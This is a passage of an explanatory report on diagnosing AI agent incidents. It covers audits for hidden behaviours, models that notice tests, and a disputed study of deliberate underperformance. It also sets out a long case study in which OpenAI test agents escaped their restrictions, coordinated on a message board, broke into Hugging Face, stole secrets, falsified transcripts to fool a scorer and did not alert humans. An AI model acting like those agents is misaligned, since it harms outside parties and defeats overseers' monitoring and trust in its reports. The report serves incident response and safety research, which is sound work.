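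Self-reports provide some evidence. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) found that models rated themselves as more harmful after training made them misaligned, and less harmful after further training realigned them. But developers can train a model to deny its behavior, so a denial is weaker evidence than an admission.

### Interpretability and version comparison

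Investigators with access to a model's internals may be able to find behavior that the model won't disclose. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench* with 56 models. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country, and not to disclose it. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

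| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up varied conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes varied openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
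| Adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Interpretability tools, which read or alter the model's internal activity, helped with some of the easier targets. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions and had received the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations.

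A tool that finds useful evidence does not necessarily help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues observed that the investigator agent sometimes used a tool too little, couldn't separate its useful results from noise, or failed to turn them into the right hypothesis. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better. AuditBench's task also differs from an incident investigation, because the shop already knows that its agent overpaid and wants to know why. AuditBench shows how hard it is to find an unknown tendency, a problem that matters more to a developer deciding whether other users are at risk.

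Comparing versions can show whether a training update made a behavior more likely. The interpretability company Goodfire uses a method that exaggerates the difference between a model before and after an update. At each token, the method calculates

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

where α is a positive number that sets the amount of exaggeration. The scores are logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose an update raises the odds of a dangerous token against a harmless one from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000. If α is 3, the method multiplies the new odds by 10 three more times, to 1 in 100. Investigators can then find the behavior in far fewer runs. But they have changed the model to find it, so they can't use the amplified rate as an estimate of how often the real one misbehaves.

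*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* adds a method that looks for the main direction in which training changed the model's weights. These techniques need access to both versions of the model, and often to their internals, so the shop would have to ask the developer to run them. Even the developer may not find a clear cause. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in training for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, though it suspects newer training environments and found that such reasoning had decreased across its released models over time. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

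### Rare events and missing context

Testing an agent's motive depends on reproducing the behavior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that investigators need at least the full message history and a saved copy of the file system. Even these may not be enough if the agent used live outside services, because another model would have to simulate their replies.

An investigator with less access can support only weaker conclusions. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) says that someone who has only a model's inputs and outputs should report how it behaved and avoid firm claims about the cause. It recommends asking the provider for evidence early, since a model update may make the behavior harder to reproduce.

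Rare behavior also takes many more runs to test. The figures below are for an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level.

| Rate before the change | Rate after it | Runs needed with and without the change |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35% | About 40 each |
| 13% | 6.5% | About 320 each |
| 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 each |

Restarting the agent just before the bad step can help because the recorded text already contains the unusual events that led to it. But a result from that point provides little evidence of how often the agent would get there.

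A replay can also leave out the detail that set off the behavior. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that had become misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Common fixes seemed to remove the problem in standard tests, but the models could still misbehave when the context contained certain triggers. The engineer should therefore replay an exact copy of the original conversation, including anything that looks irrelevant, before trying a simplified version.

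### Models that notice the test

A clean replay is weaker evidence if the model may have suspected a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Tests are more convincing when they are built from real conversations. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model continue them as the user. In 900 tests, the tested model never said outright that it was being tested, and it expressed uncertainty about this in only five. An AI judge also compared sessions with other real ones for realism. It rated the continued sessions as more realistic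 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for tests built from scratch.

The method also gave evidence about motive. All three models sometimes got past protections on a locked file. After the researchers explicitly prohibited this in the project's instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 did not. Uncertainty about the rule could explain the first two models' earlier behavior, but it does not readily explain why Kimi K3 continued.

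Singh and Kroiz distinguish a model that notices its setting is artificial from one that works out what the test measures and changes its behavior. In the funding email case, Kimi K2.5 warned investors about equally often whether or not it mentioned that it might be in a test. This is reassuring only if the model mentions a test whenever it suspects one, and it might have suspected one in every run but mentioned it in only a few.

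### Whether a model has one motive

When we ask why an agent acted, we assume that it had a reason that would also apply elsewhere. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* acknowledges that one part of a model might drive an action while another part represents it as wrong. A model might also play different characters in different contexts. The post therefore defines a motive as a simple factor that helps explain behavior across many contexts. Under this definition, investigators can test for a motive without assuming that the model has humanlike desires, but they can't establish one from a single incident.

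UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* tests how far such factors apply across models. Researchers randomly switched 12 features of the situation on or off in more than 600,000 runs of 23 models across 11 environments. Six of the features, such as a threat to shut the model down, were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system protecting its own goals. The other six included instructions not to misbehave and incidental details such as the date.

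Strategic features explained about half of the changes in behavior. A conflict between the model's goals and those of the people in the scenario raised the rate of unsanctioned actions by a factor of roughly 1.5. UK AISI takes this as partial evidence of genuine misalignment in those situations, but notes that a different choice of features might have given a different split. The experiment also can't show why the conflict mattered. The conflict might have given the model a reason to delete a message, or only drawn its attention to the chance to do so.

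### The dispute over o3

The arithmetic case led to a disagreement about how much these experiments can prove. The models read in a file that if they scored above 50%, developers would remove the models' knowledge of arithmetic instead of deploying them. Singh and Kroiz rewrote the material in two ways so that the models were less likely to read it as a request for a low score. Deliberate underperformance almost disappeared in DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3, so Singh and Kroiz concluded that confusion about the user's wishes explained nearly all of it.

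A researcher who worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an earlier study of o3, objected that some combination of changes can make almost any misbehavior disappear, so its disappearance does not prove confusion. A confused model should also have scored badly when the file attached unrelated consequences to a high score, but o3 showed no significant drop. It did underperform when the consequence was losing its knowledge or not being deployed, even in some prompts without the sentence that Singh and Kroiz thought had confused it. The researcher warned that models often convince themselves that the user wants what they are about to do, so investigators who readily accept confusion as an excuse will clear models that understood what the user wanted.

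Singh and Kroiz replied that their changes targeted only the confusion and did not tell the models to stop underperforming. They had designed the changes for R1 and applied them to o3 without adjusting them, so they had not searched for a version that worked. But they agreed that the additional results answered their objection to the earlier study. They said they regretted wording their conclusion about o3 so strongly, though they remained confident about R1.

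The objector has the better case on o3, because Singh and Kroiz tested what should happen if the model was confused but not what should happen if it cared about the consequences. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make the opposite complaint, that many studies are too quick to find humanlike misalignment. An investigator can meet both objections by writing down, before running the tests, which result would count against each explanation.

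### What the shop can test in an hour

If the settings history shows no change and nobody finds more planted text, the engineer has to consider whether the model knowingly exceeded the refund limit. She can start by reading the reasoning it wrote just before the refund, which takes minutes. She can then run four versions of the conversation, 20 times each, in an isolated copy with a simulated payments tool. At five minutes per run, with ten running at once, the 80 runs would take 40 minutes.

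| Version | Result that would be informative |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of the original | Shows how often the fault returns |
| The $100 limit repeated just before the refund | If overpayments stop, the model may have overlooked the limit |
| An approved way to pass large refunds to a manager | If overpayments stop, the model may have broken the limit to finish the job |
| The customer's claim reduced to less than $100 | If the agent still pays $480, pressure from the customer is an unlikely motive |

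Twenty runs are enough to detect a fall from 90% to 45%, but not one from 13% to 6.5%. Results from the second version are also inconclusive on their own, because a model that knowingly exploited a vague rule might obey a firmer one. The engineer should therefore show fresh copies of the model the conversation with the refund removed, and ask whether the agent may pay $480. If they nearly always say no, the model was able to apply the rule, so a simple misunderstanding is less likely.

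Detecting smaller effects takes hundreds of runs and perhaps a day or two. Comparing model versions, examining internals and looking for a cause in training can take weeks and require the developer's help. The shop can resume refunds before those results arrive if it enforces the $100 limit in the payments software. It should wait for the results before giving the same model a job where no such limit is possible.

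## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a diagnostic case

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded private code. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside investigators each learned the facts at different times, so the incident shows what responders could reasonably have concluded at each stage.

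### Six weeks of warnings

The earliest signs came during training. On May 12, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note on Artifactory, an internal service from which OpenAI's agents installed software, asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and by May 26 some had got past the restrictions on internet access. Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and going online without permission, according to OpenAI's August 26 technical report.

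At the time of the sighting in May, the agent might have been confused, the settings might have been wrong, or the models might have been learning a habit. Searching other runs would have helped, since a habit would leave many odd traces rather than one. The sighting justified that search, though perhaps not yet a shutdown. OpenAI searched after the break-in and found that serious cases of unauthorized communication had risen sharply during a training run behind the main model.

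On June 27, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test in which each agent must use one specified flaw in a practice program to get hidden text, called the flag. They also noticed the message board. On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

Scanning alone was weak evidence of misbehavior, because a hacking test produces signs of hacking even when the agents keep to their targets. The message board was much stronger evidence, because nothing in the task called for one. Stopping a test is also cheap compared with an attack on another company. If, to use invented figures, stopping would have wasted $100,000 and an attack would have cost $10 million, then stopping was worthwhile if the chance of an attack exceeded 1%. Agents that were already probing the research network probably posed a greater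 risk than that.

Late on July 4, heavy use by the agents crashed Artifactory. The next day, responders found an unauthorized user account and unauthorized software on it. OpenAI took the service offline, saved its storage, revoked credentials, fixed the flaw and brought up a rebuilt version. These steps would have been right against a human intruder. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were online again.

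OpenAI had repaired a security hole, but its agents were still looking for holes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Other staff had seen it in May and June. The title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) is a fair description of these weeks. Anyone who had all three pieces of evidence on July 7 should have restarted a few agents under close watch, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands.

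### What Hugging Face could see

The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday, July 11. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion, and Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the whole attack, but the company didn't know which model the system used.

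Hugging Face considered two possibilities, both of which assumed that a malicious person was in charge: a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or a freely downloadable model without any. It did not consider the true cause, a test that had escaped from an AI company. This omission did little harm to containment, because Hugging Face had to close the flaws, replace the stolen credentials and rebuild the affected machines whoever was responsible. But only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, and agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until July 19.

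Hugging Face wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked the material because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that it ran on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one.

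The attack had slowed before the lockout. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. A responder who saw only the falling activity might have wrongly credited a defensive measure.

### Two companies, one incident

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, a security tool flagged unusual activity from accounts linked to Artifactory. The activity could have come from an outside intruder, stolen staff credentials or faulty software, but responders had good reason to suspect agents from the start because agents had compromised the same service two weeks earlier.

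Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a cloud store and took control of an underlying machine. OpenAI did not need to identify the source of the activity before pausing the agents. A pause would have been a useful test, since activity that stopped with the agents probably came from them.

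On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. The discovery suggested a connection but did not prove one, because stolen credentials can pass from one attacker to another. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found OpenAI's server name and the same storage account. An unrelated attacker would be very unlikely to leave both. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the point at which OpenAI realized that both companies were dealing with the same incident.

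Containment took longer to complete. By July 23, OpenAI had reported shutting down the family of research models behind most of the attack. It later found one more version and shut it down on July 29.

### Six days on site

OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on July 21 and gave a first diagnosis. It said all the evidence suggested that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had gone to Hugging Face to get the answers. This was a reasonable theory one day after OpenAI made the connection, but OpenAI stated it confidently.

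OpenAI then let in outside investigators. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their conclusions changed as the data grew.

| Visit | Transcripts they had | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 280 | They could draw no confident conclusions, because they did not know what was missing |
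| August 5–6 | About 285 | They understood the agents' reasoning better, but learned that the set covered only about 30% of the activity |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | They could trace who had directed whom, and discovered that agents had altered some transcripts |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, a method that could easily miss agents that organized the work without touching Hugging Face. The investigators had at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. To check that the final set was nearly complete, they took 100 random messages from the board, looked for the agent that wrote each one, and found a likely author for 99.

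The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens each, too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. Wijk and colleagues say the work would otherwise have been impossible in the time available, but that a careful human researcher would have avoided most of the AI readers' mistakes. One AI reader missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

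The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were investigating. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the first reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the submission. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. An AI investigator needs checking when the agents it investigates include copies of the same model, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them.

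The investigators also couldn't run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They therefore had to infer its motives from what the agents wrote and did, without rerunning it under changed conditions.

### What the agents wanted

An AI reader examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and listed the reasons that appeared in their reasoning.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
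|---|---|
| Learn about the test's scorer, or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Follow another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the practice program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons, so the top two rows do little to distinguish the explanations. When the reader chose one main reason for each agent, about 60% wanted to understand or reach the scorer and about 30% wanted solutions or records of other runs. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels closely and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

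Better evidence of the agents' motive is that, within hours of setting up the July message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. If they had only wanted answers, they could have submitted the flags and stopped. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Many were also confident that their tasks were impossible, which would leave no honest solution to steal. They hoped that records of other runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked.

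The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the flags they already had would have passed, and the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

The remedy depends on the agents' motive. Better protection for the answers would stop agents that want to steal them, but not agents that already have the answers and are trying to satisfy a grader. Those agents need an acceptable way to report an impossible task, and training that doesn't reward them for fooling graders. OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, although its shorter summary says that many agents continued for days after they had the flag.

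A desire to pass the test may not explain all of the agents' behavior, because some risked or ended their own runs to gather information for others. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." That agent had plenty of budget left but believed it had already ruined its chances by seeing the flag. It may therefore have thought it had little to lose, so its sacrifice is weak evidence that it valued other agents for their own sake. OpenAI had also trained the models to collaborate, so the agent could have acted out of habit.

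### How the causes combined

Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat. OpenAI had not meant to include any, but ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, though some of these may have been very hard rather than impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents seldom gave up, and those that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

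Many separate failures became a joint project because the agents could communicate through the shared software service. An agent working alone would have had to find every weakness itself. On the board, one agent's discovery reached hundreds of others, and agents whose runs were ending passed their notes to newer ones.

The agents knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the 10 to 30 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, no agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. An agent in another transcript refused to join the attack. Another decided against deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the access it had stolen. A third gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. Across all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none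 did.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had cheated rather than gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." The evidence on motive fits his view that the agent cheated, but saying it did what it was asked is too generous. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw, and they discussed this limit at length while trying to get around it.

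Example and pressure from other agents also mattered. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Most were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the board, but the board's influence helps explain why they all turned to the same target within hours.

Finally, nobody was monitoring the runs. OpenAI already had software that read the chains of thought of its internal coding agents, but it had mostly excluded research runs like these. OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote, though OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what to look for.

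The tests had also run without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and scaffold from its coding product cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of their previous rate. The experiments changed both at once, so they don't show which one helped, but they suggest that the same kind of model can be far less dangerous in a different setting.

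### Transcripts that were partly false

The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But more skillful falsification would be harder to detect, so the true share may be higher. The investigators' first search for deception had missed the falsification entirely.

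OpenAI's technical report says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Yet the investigators found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. The two statements may concern different logs, but a responder should plan as if they concern the same ones.

If agents had altered 7% of the shop's traces at random, a set of twelve would have a 58% chance of including at least one altered trace. Investigators can still use such traces, but should not base a conclusion on a single entry unless another agent's trace or an independent record supports it. The message board helped in this case because the investigators could compare what one agent sent with what others received.

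### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 to July 13 and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. This scope left out the message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also left out how training had produced the behavior, whether the safeguards were adequate and how well OpenAI had investigated. OpenAI could redact anything not already public. It allowed only 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. It also removed details of how the main model was trained and used.

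Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, highlighted what OpenAI still had not disclosed. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had asked for more details and that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena.

Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. They took no payment apart from the credits, and they praise OpenAI for inviting outsiders early and answering their requests for data. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but they stand by their "substantive claims and conclusions".

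Their results give that defense some support. They disagreed with OpenAI's first account of the motive, published the finding about false transcripts, and obtained a much fuller dataset after pointing out gaps in the earlier one. The narrow scope is a more serious limitation than the redactions. Someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's other models most needs to know how training produced this behavior, and only OpenAI has answered that question.

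### OpenAI's new rules for stopping

OpenAI has since extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams paged can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools to halt a type of test across the company, and to stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page. A new escalation protocol will define which behaviors need a response and who may pause, isolate or restart a system.

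On June 27, responders let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new 30-minute rule would have required them to stop it unless they could show that the alert was false. If the rule had covered the July 19 alert and someone had received the page at once, responders would have paused the agents by about 12:33 UTC, two hours before the agents read the cloud secrets. The rule suits tests, where a false alarm wastes only some research time.

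## What site reliability engineering adds

OpenAI's 30-minute rule resembles a much older habit among engineers who run large websites of limiting the damage before explaining it. Their discipline, site reliability engineering, began at Google more than two decades ago, according to Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues in *AI in SRE*. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in a Google handbook, tells engineers in a major outage to ignore any initial impulse to look for the cause. Student pilots similarly learn that in an emergency they must fly the airplane before they work out what is wrong with it.

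### The troubleshooting loop

Once the service is stable, the engineer looks for the cause, starting with a problem report. The report should give the expected behavior, the actual behavior and, if possible, a way to reproduce the problem. She examines the system's telemetry and logs, thinks of causes that could explain them, and tests each one. She can test a theory by checking whether the system's state matches it, or by "treating" the system, which means changing it in a controlled way and watching the result. If the theory fails, she goes back to the evidence and forms another.

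Doctors reason in much the same way, but an engineer can often try a risky fix on a copy of the system first. Google advises testing the most likely causes first, unless the test is dangerous, and writing down every change so that someone can reverse it. A test can also disturb what it measures. For example, turning on detailed logging may make a slow system slower.

One of Google's cases illustrates the loop. A customer's application had become almost ten times slower, although its traffic hadn't grown and nobody had released new software that day. Engineers suspected inefficient database queries, but dropped the theory when they noticed that images, which didn't come from the database, were loading slowly too. The customer had a public launch the following week, so the engineers recommended more powerful machines while they kept looking for the cause.

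The cause was an old bug that saved a new access record whenever anyone visited a certain path. A security scanner had created thousands of these records in half an hour, and the application was checking all of them on every request. The data had changed without any change to the software. An agent's memory could fill with bad notes in the same way, and a list of software releases would not show the problem.

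### What changed, and how to undo it

Engineers usually begin by asking what changed. Google explains that a working system tends to keep working until something acts on it, such as a new setting or a different kind of traffic.

This clue is more useful when changes are rare. In the shop's worked example, finding a change to the refund settings that day favored a wrong configuration by eight to one, because if the configuration were not at fault, such a change would turn up on only one day in ten. If the shop changed those settings every day, the engineer would learn almost nothing from finding a change. She would have to compare the time of the change with the time of the first bad refund.

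A recent change is also easy to reverse, so engineers often undo it before they know whether it was responsible. *Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) describes rollback, the return to an earlier version, as probably the most common "generic mitigation", an action that reduces the harm from many kinds of outage and doesn't require fully understanding the current one. Mace, an engineer at Google, argues that making people find causes faster is very hard and building an undo button in advance is much easier, so teams should measure how quickly they reduce the harm, not how quickly they find the perfect fix.

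An emergency action can still make things worse. During a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, engineers tried a risky way of shedding load, which set off a chain of further failures. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues conclude in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* that the risk of a remedy should match the severity of the outage, and that teams should test their remedies beforehand. Mace adds that far too many teams believe they have a safe rollback and discover during an outage that they don't.

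AI coding tools are making rollback riskier because they let teams release many more changes. If dozens have gone out since the last good version, restoring that version also removes any security fixes among them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend switching off only the faulty feature where possible. The shop's engineer did this when she disabled refunds and left the rest of the agent running.

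### How engineers reasoned at Etsy

Allspaw's thesis, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (2015), is a study of how engineers at the online marketplace Etsy handled a real outage. Allspaw pieced together their reasoning from chat transcripts, the graphs they looked at, records of code changes, and interviews. *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), a summary of the thesis, gives the timeline.

At 1:06 p.m. on December 4, 2014, during the holiday shopping season, people reported that Etsy's homepage was showing a generic list of trending items instead of personalized ones. Five infrastructure engineers and three product engineers investigated. By 1:18 they had noticed that requests for the page's sidebar data had become much slower. By 1:32 they had traced the errors to a single shop, whose owner had closed it. They suspected the part of the sidebar that featured shops, but at 1:36 they discovered that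 a post on Etsy's blog linked to the closed shop. They took down the post, and by 2:15 the sidebar was back without its blog section.

The team discussed five hypotheses in that time. Most of its work went into reducing the effects of the failure, with full recovery left for later. Allspaw identified four rules of thumb:

1. Look first for a recent change to the software.
2. If none fits, consider anything that might have contributed.
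3. Choose the theory that comes to mind most easily, because the signs resemble a memorable past incident or a recent one.
4. Trust a colleague's review of a fix more than automated tests.

On two occasions the engineers released a change before the tests had finished.

The first rule would not have been enough in this outage, because a closed shop and a blog post caused it. The third rule is fast but favors familiar causes. Allspaw studied one outage at one company, so the thesis describes how these engineers reasoned but doesn't measure how often such reasoning succeeds.

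### Three faults that looked like a worse model

In August 2025, users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. The models had not changed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) attributes the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that served the models.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Typical sign | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
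| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Generally worse answers | Corrected routing, September 4 |
| A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; errors in code | Rollback, complete by September 2 |
| New code exposed a bug in the compiler for those chips | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out | Rollback, September 4 to 12 |

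The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, the sharing of requests among servers, sent far more requests to the wrong servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

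Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The problem was also hard to detect from an average score. Suppose Claude normally scores 80% on a test of 1,000 questions, and misrouting lowers the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. If 0.8% of the questions are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 points, while chance alone typically moves it by more than a point. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls by 3.2 points, which is easier to notice. In either case, the test has to run on the live system, because the fault doesn't affect questions that bypass the faulty routing. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

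User reports were also confusing, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. One person could get a string of bad answers while another, using the same model, had no trouble. An engineer who tried to reproduce a complaint in a new conversation would probably have reached a healthy server. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

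The compiler fault was the hardest to reproduce. Claude calculated next-token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Different steps could then rank different tokens as most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. Engineers removed it on August 26 because they thought they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result.

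The reports looked like random variation when combined into a single measure of quality, but sorting them by model, platform, date and symptom makes the faults much easier to tell apart. Stray Thai characters point to a different fault from a general decline in quality, and the two TPU faults did not affect customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed user reports with helping to identify and isolate the bugs.

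Asking what had changed would have helped. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic did not immediately see the connection. Although the change had not created the routing fault, undoing it might have cut the number of affected requests by a factor of up to twenty while the search for the cause continued.

Anthropic could also have ended its search too early after fixing one fault. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a notice that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours and that Anthropic had rolled back the responsible update. Sonnet 4 still had problems for another week. On September 9, Anthropic listed two faults as resolved in its log, and three days later it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

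Mike Hearn, an outside programmer, criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of software separately. More unit tests might have helped, although a bug that depends on the operations around it can pass an isolated test.

Anthropic had a similar problem in the spring of 2026, this time in the scaffold. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three product changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and on April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short. At first, the company could not reproduce the problems in evaluations or through staff use. To find the harmful instruction, engineers removed lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop in quality. People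 who called the models directly through the programming interface saw no decline. Responders who suspect a model can make the same comparison, because if the model works well outside the scaffold, the scaffold is the most likely cause.

### When the model itself had changed

OpenAI's problem with GPT-4o in April 2025 looked similar from outside, but this time the company had changed how it trained the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made ChatGPT flatter users, encourage their doubts and anger, and urge them to act impulsively.

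OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI was still working out the cause after the old model had returned. One suspected cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

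The evaluations had mostly looked good before launch, and a small group of users had liked the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive numbers, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the user trial was a poor substitute because people may enjoy flattery that is bad for them.

A changed model should show its new behavior on every server, while a serving fault may appear only with a particular chip, region or route. An extra instruction can discourage flattery, but it can't correct a server that drops the right word. Restoring last month's model won't help either if it runs on the same faulty servers. The shop can't see which servers its provider uses, so it should send the provider the identifiers and times of several good and bad replies and ask what they have in common.

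### The blameless postmortem

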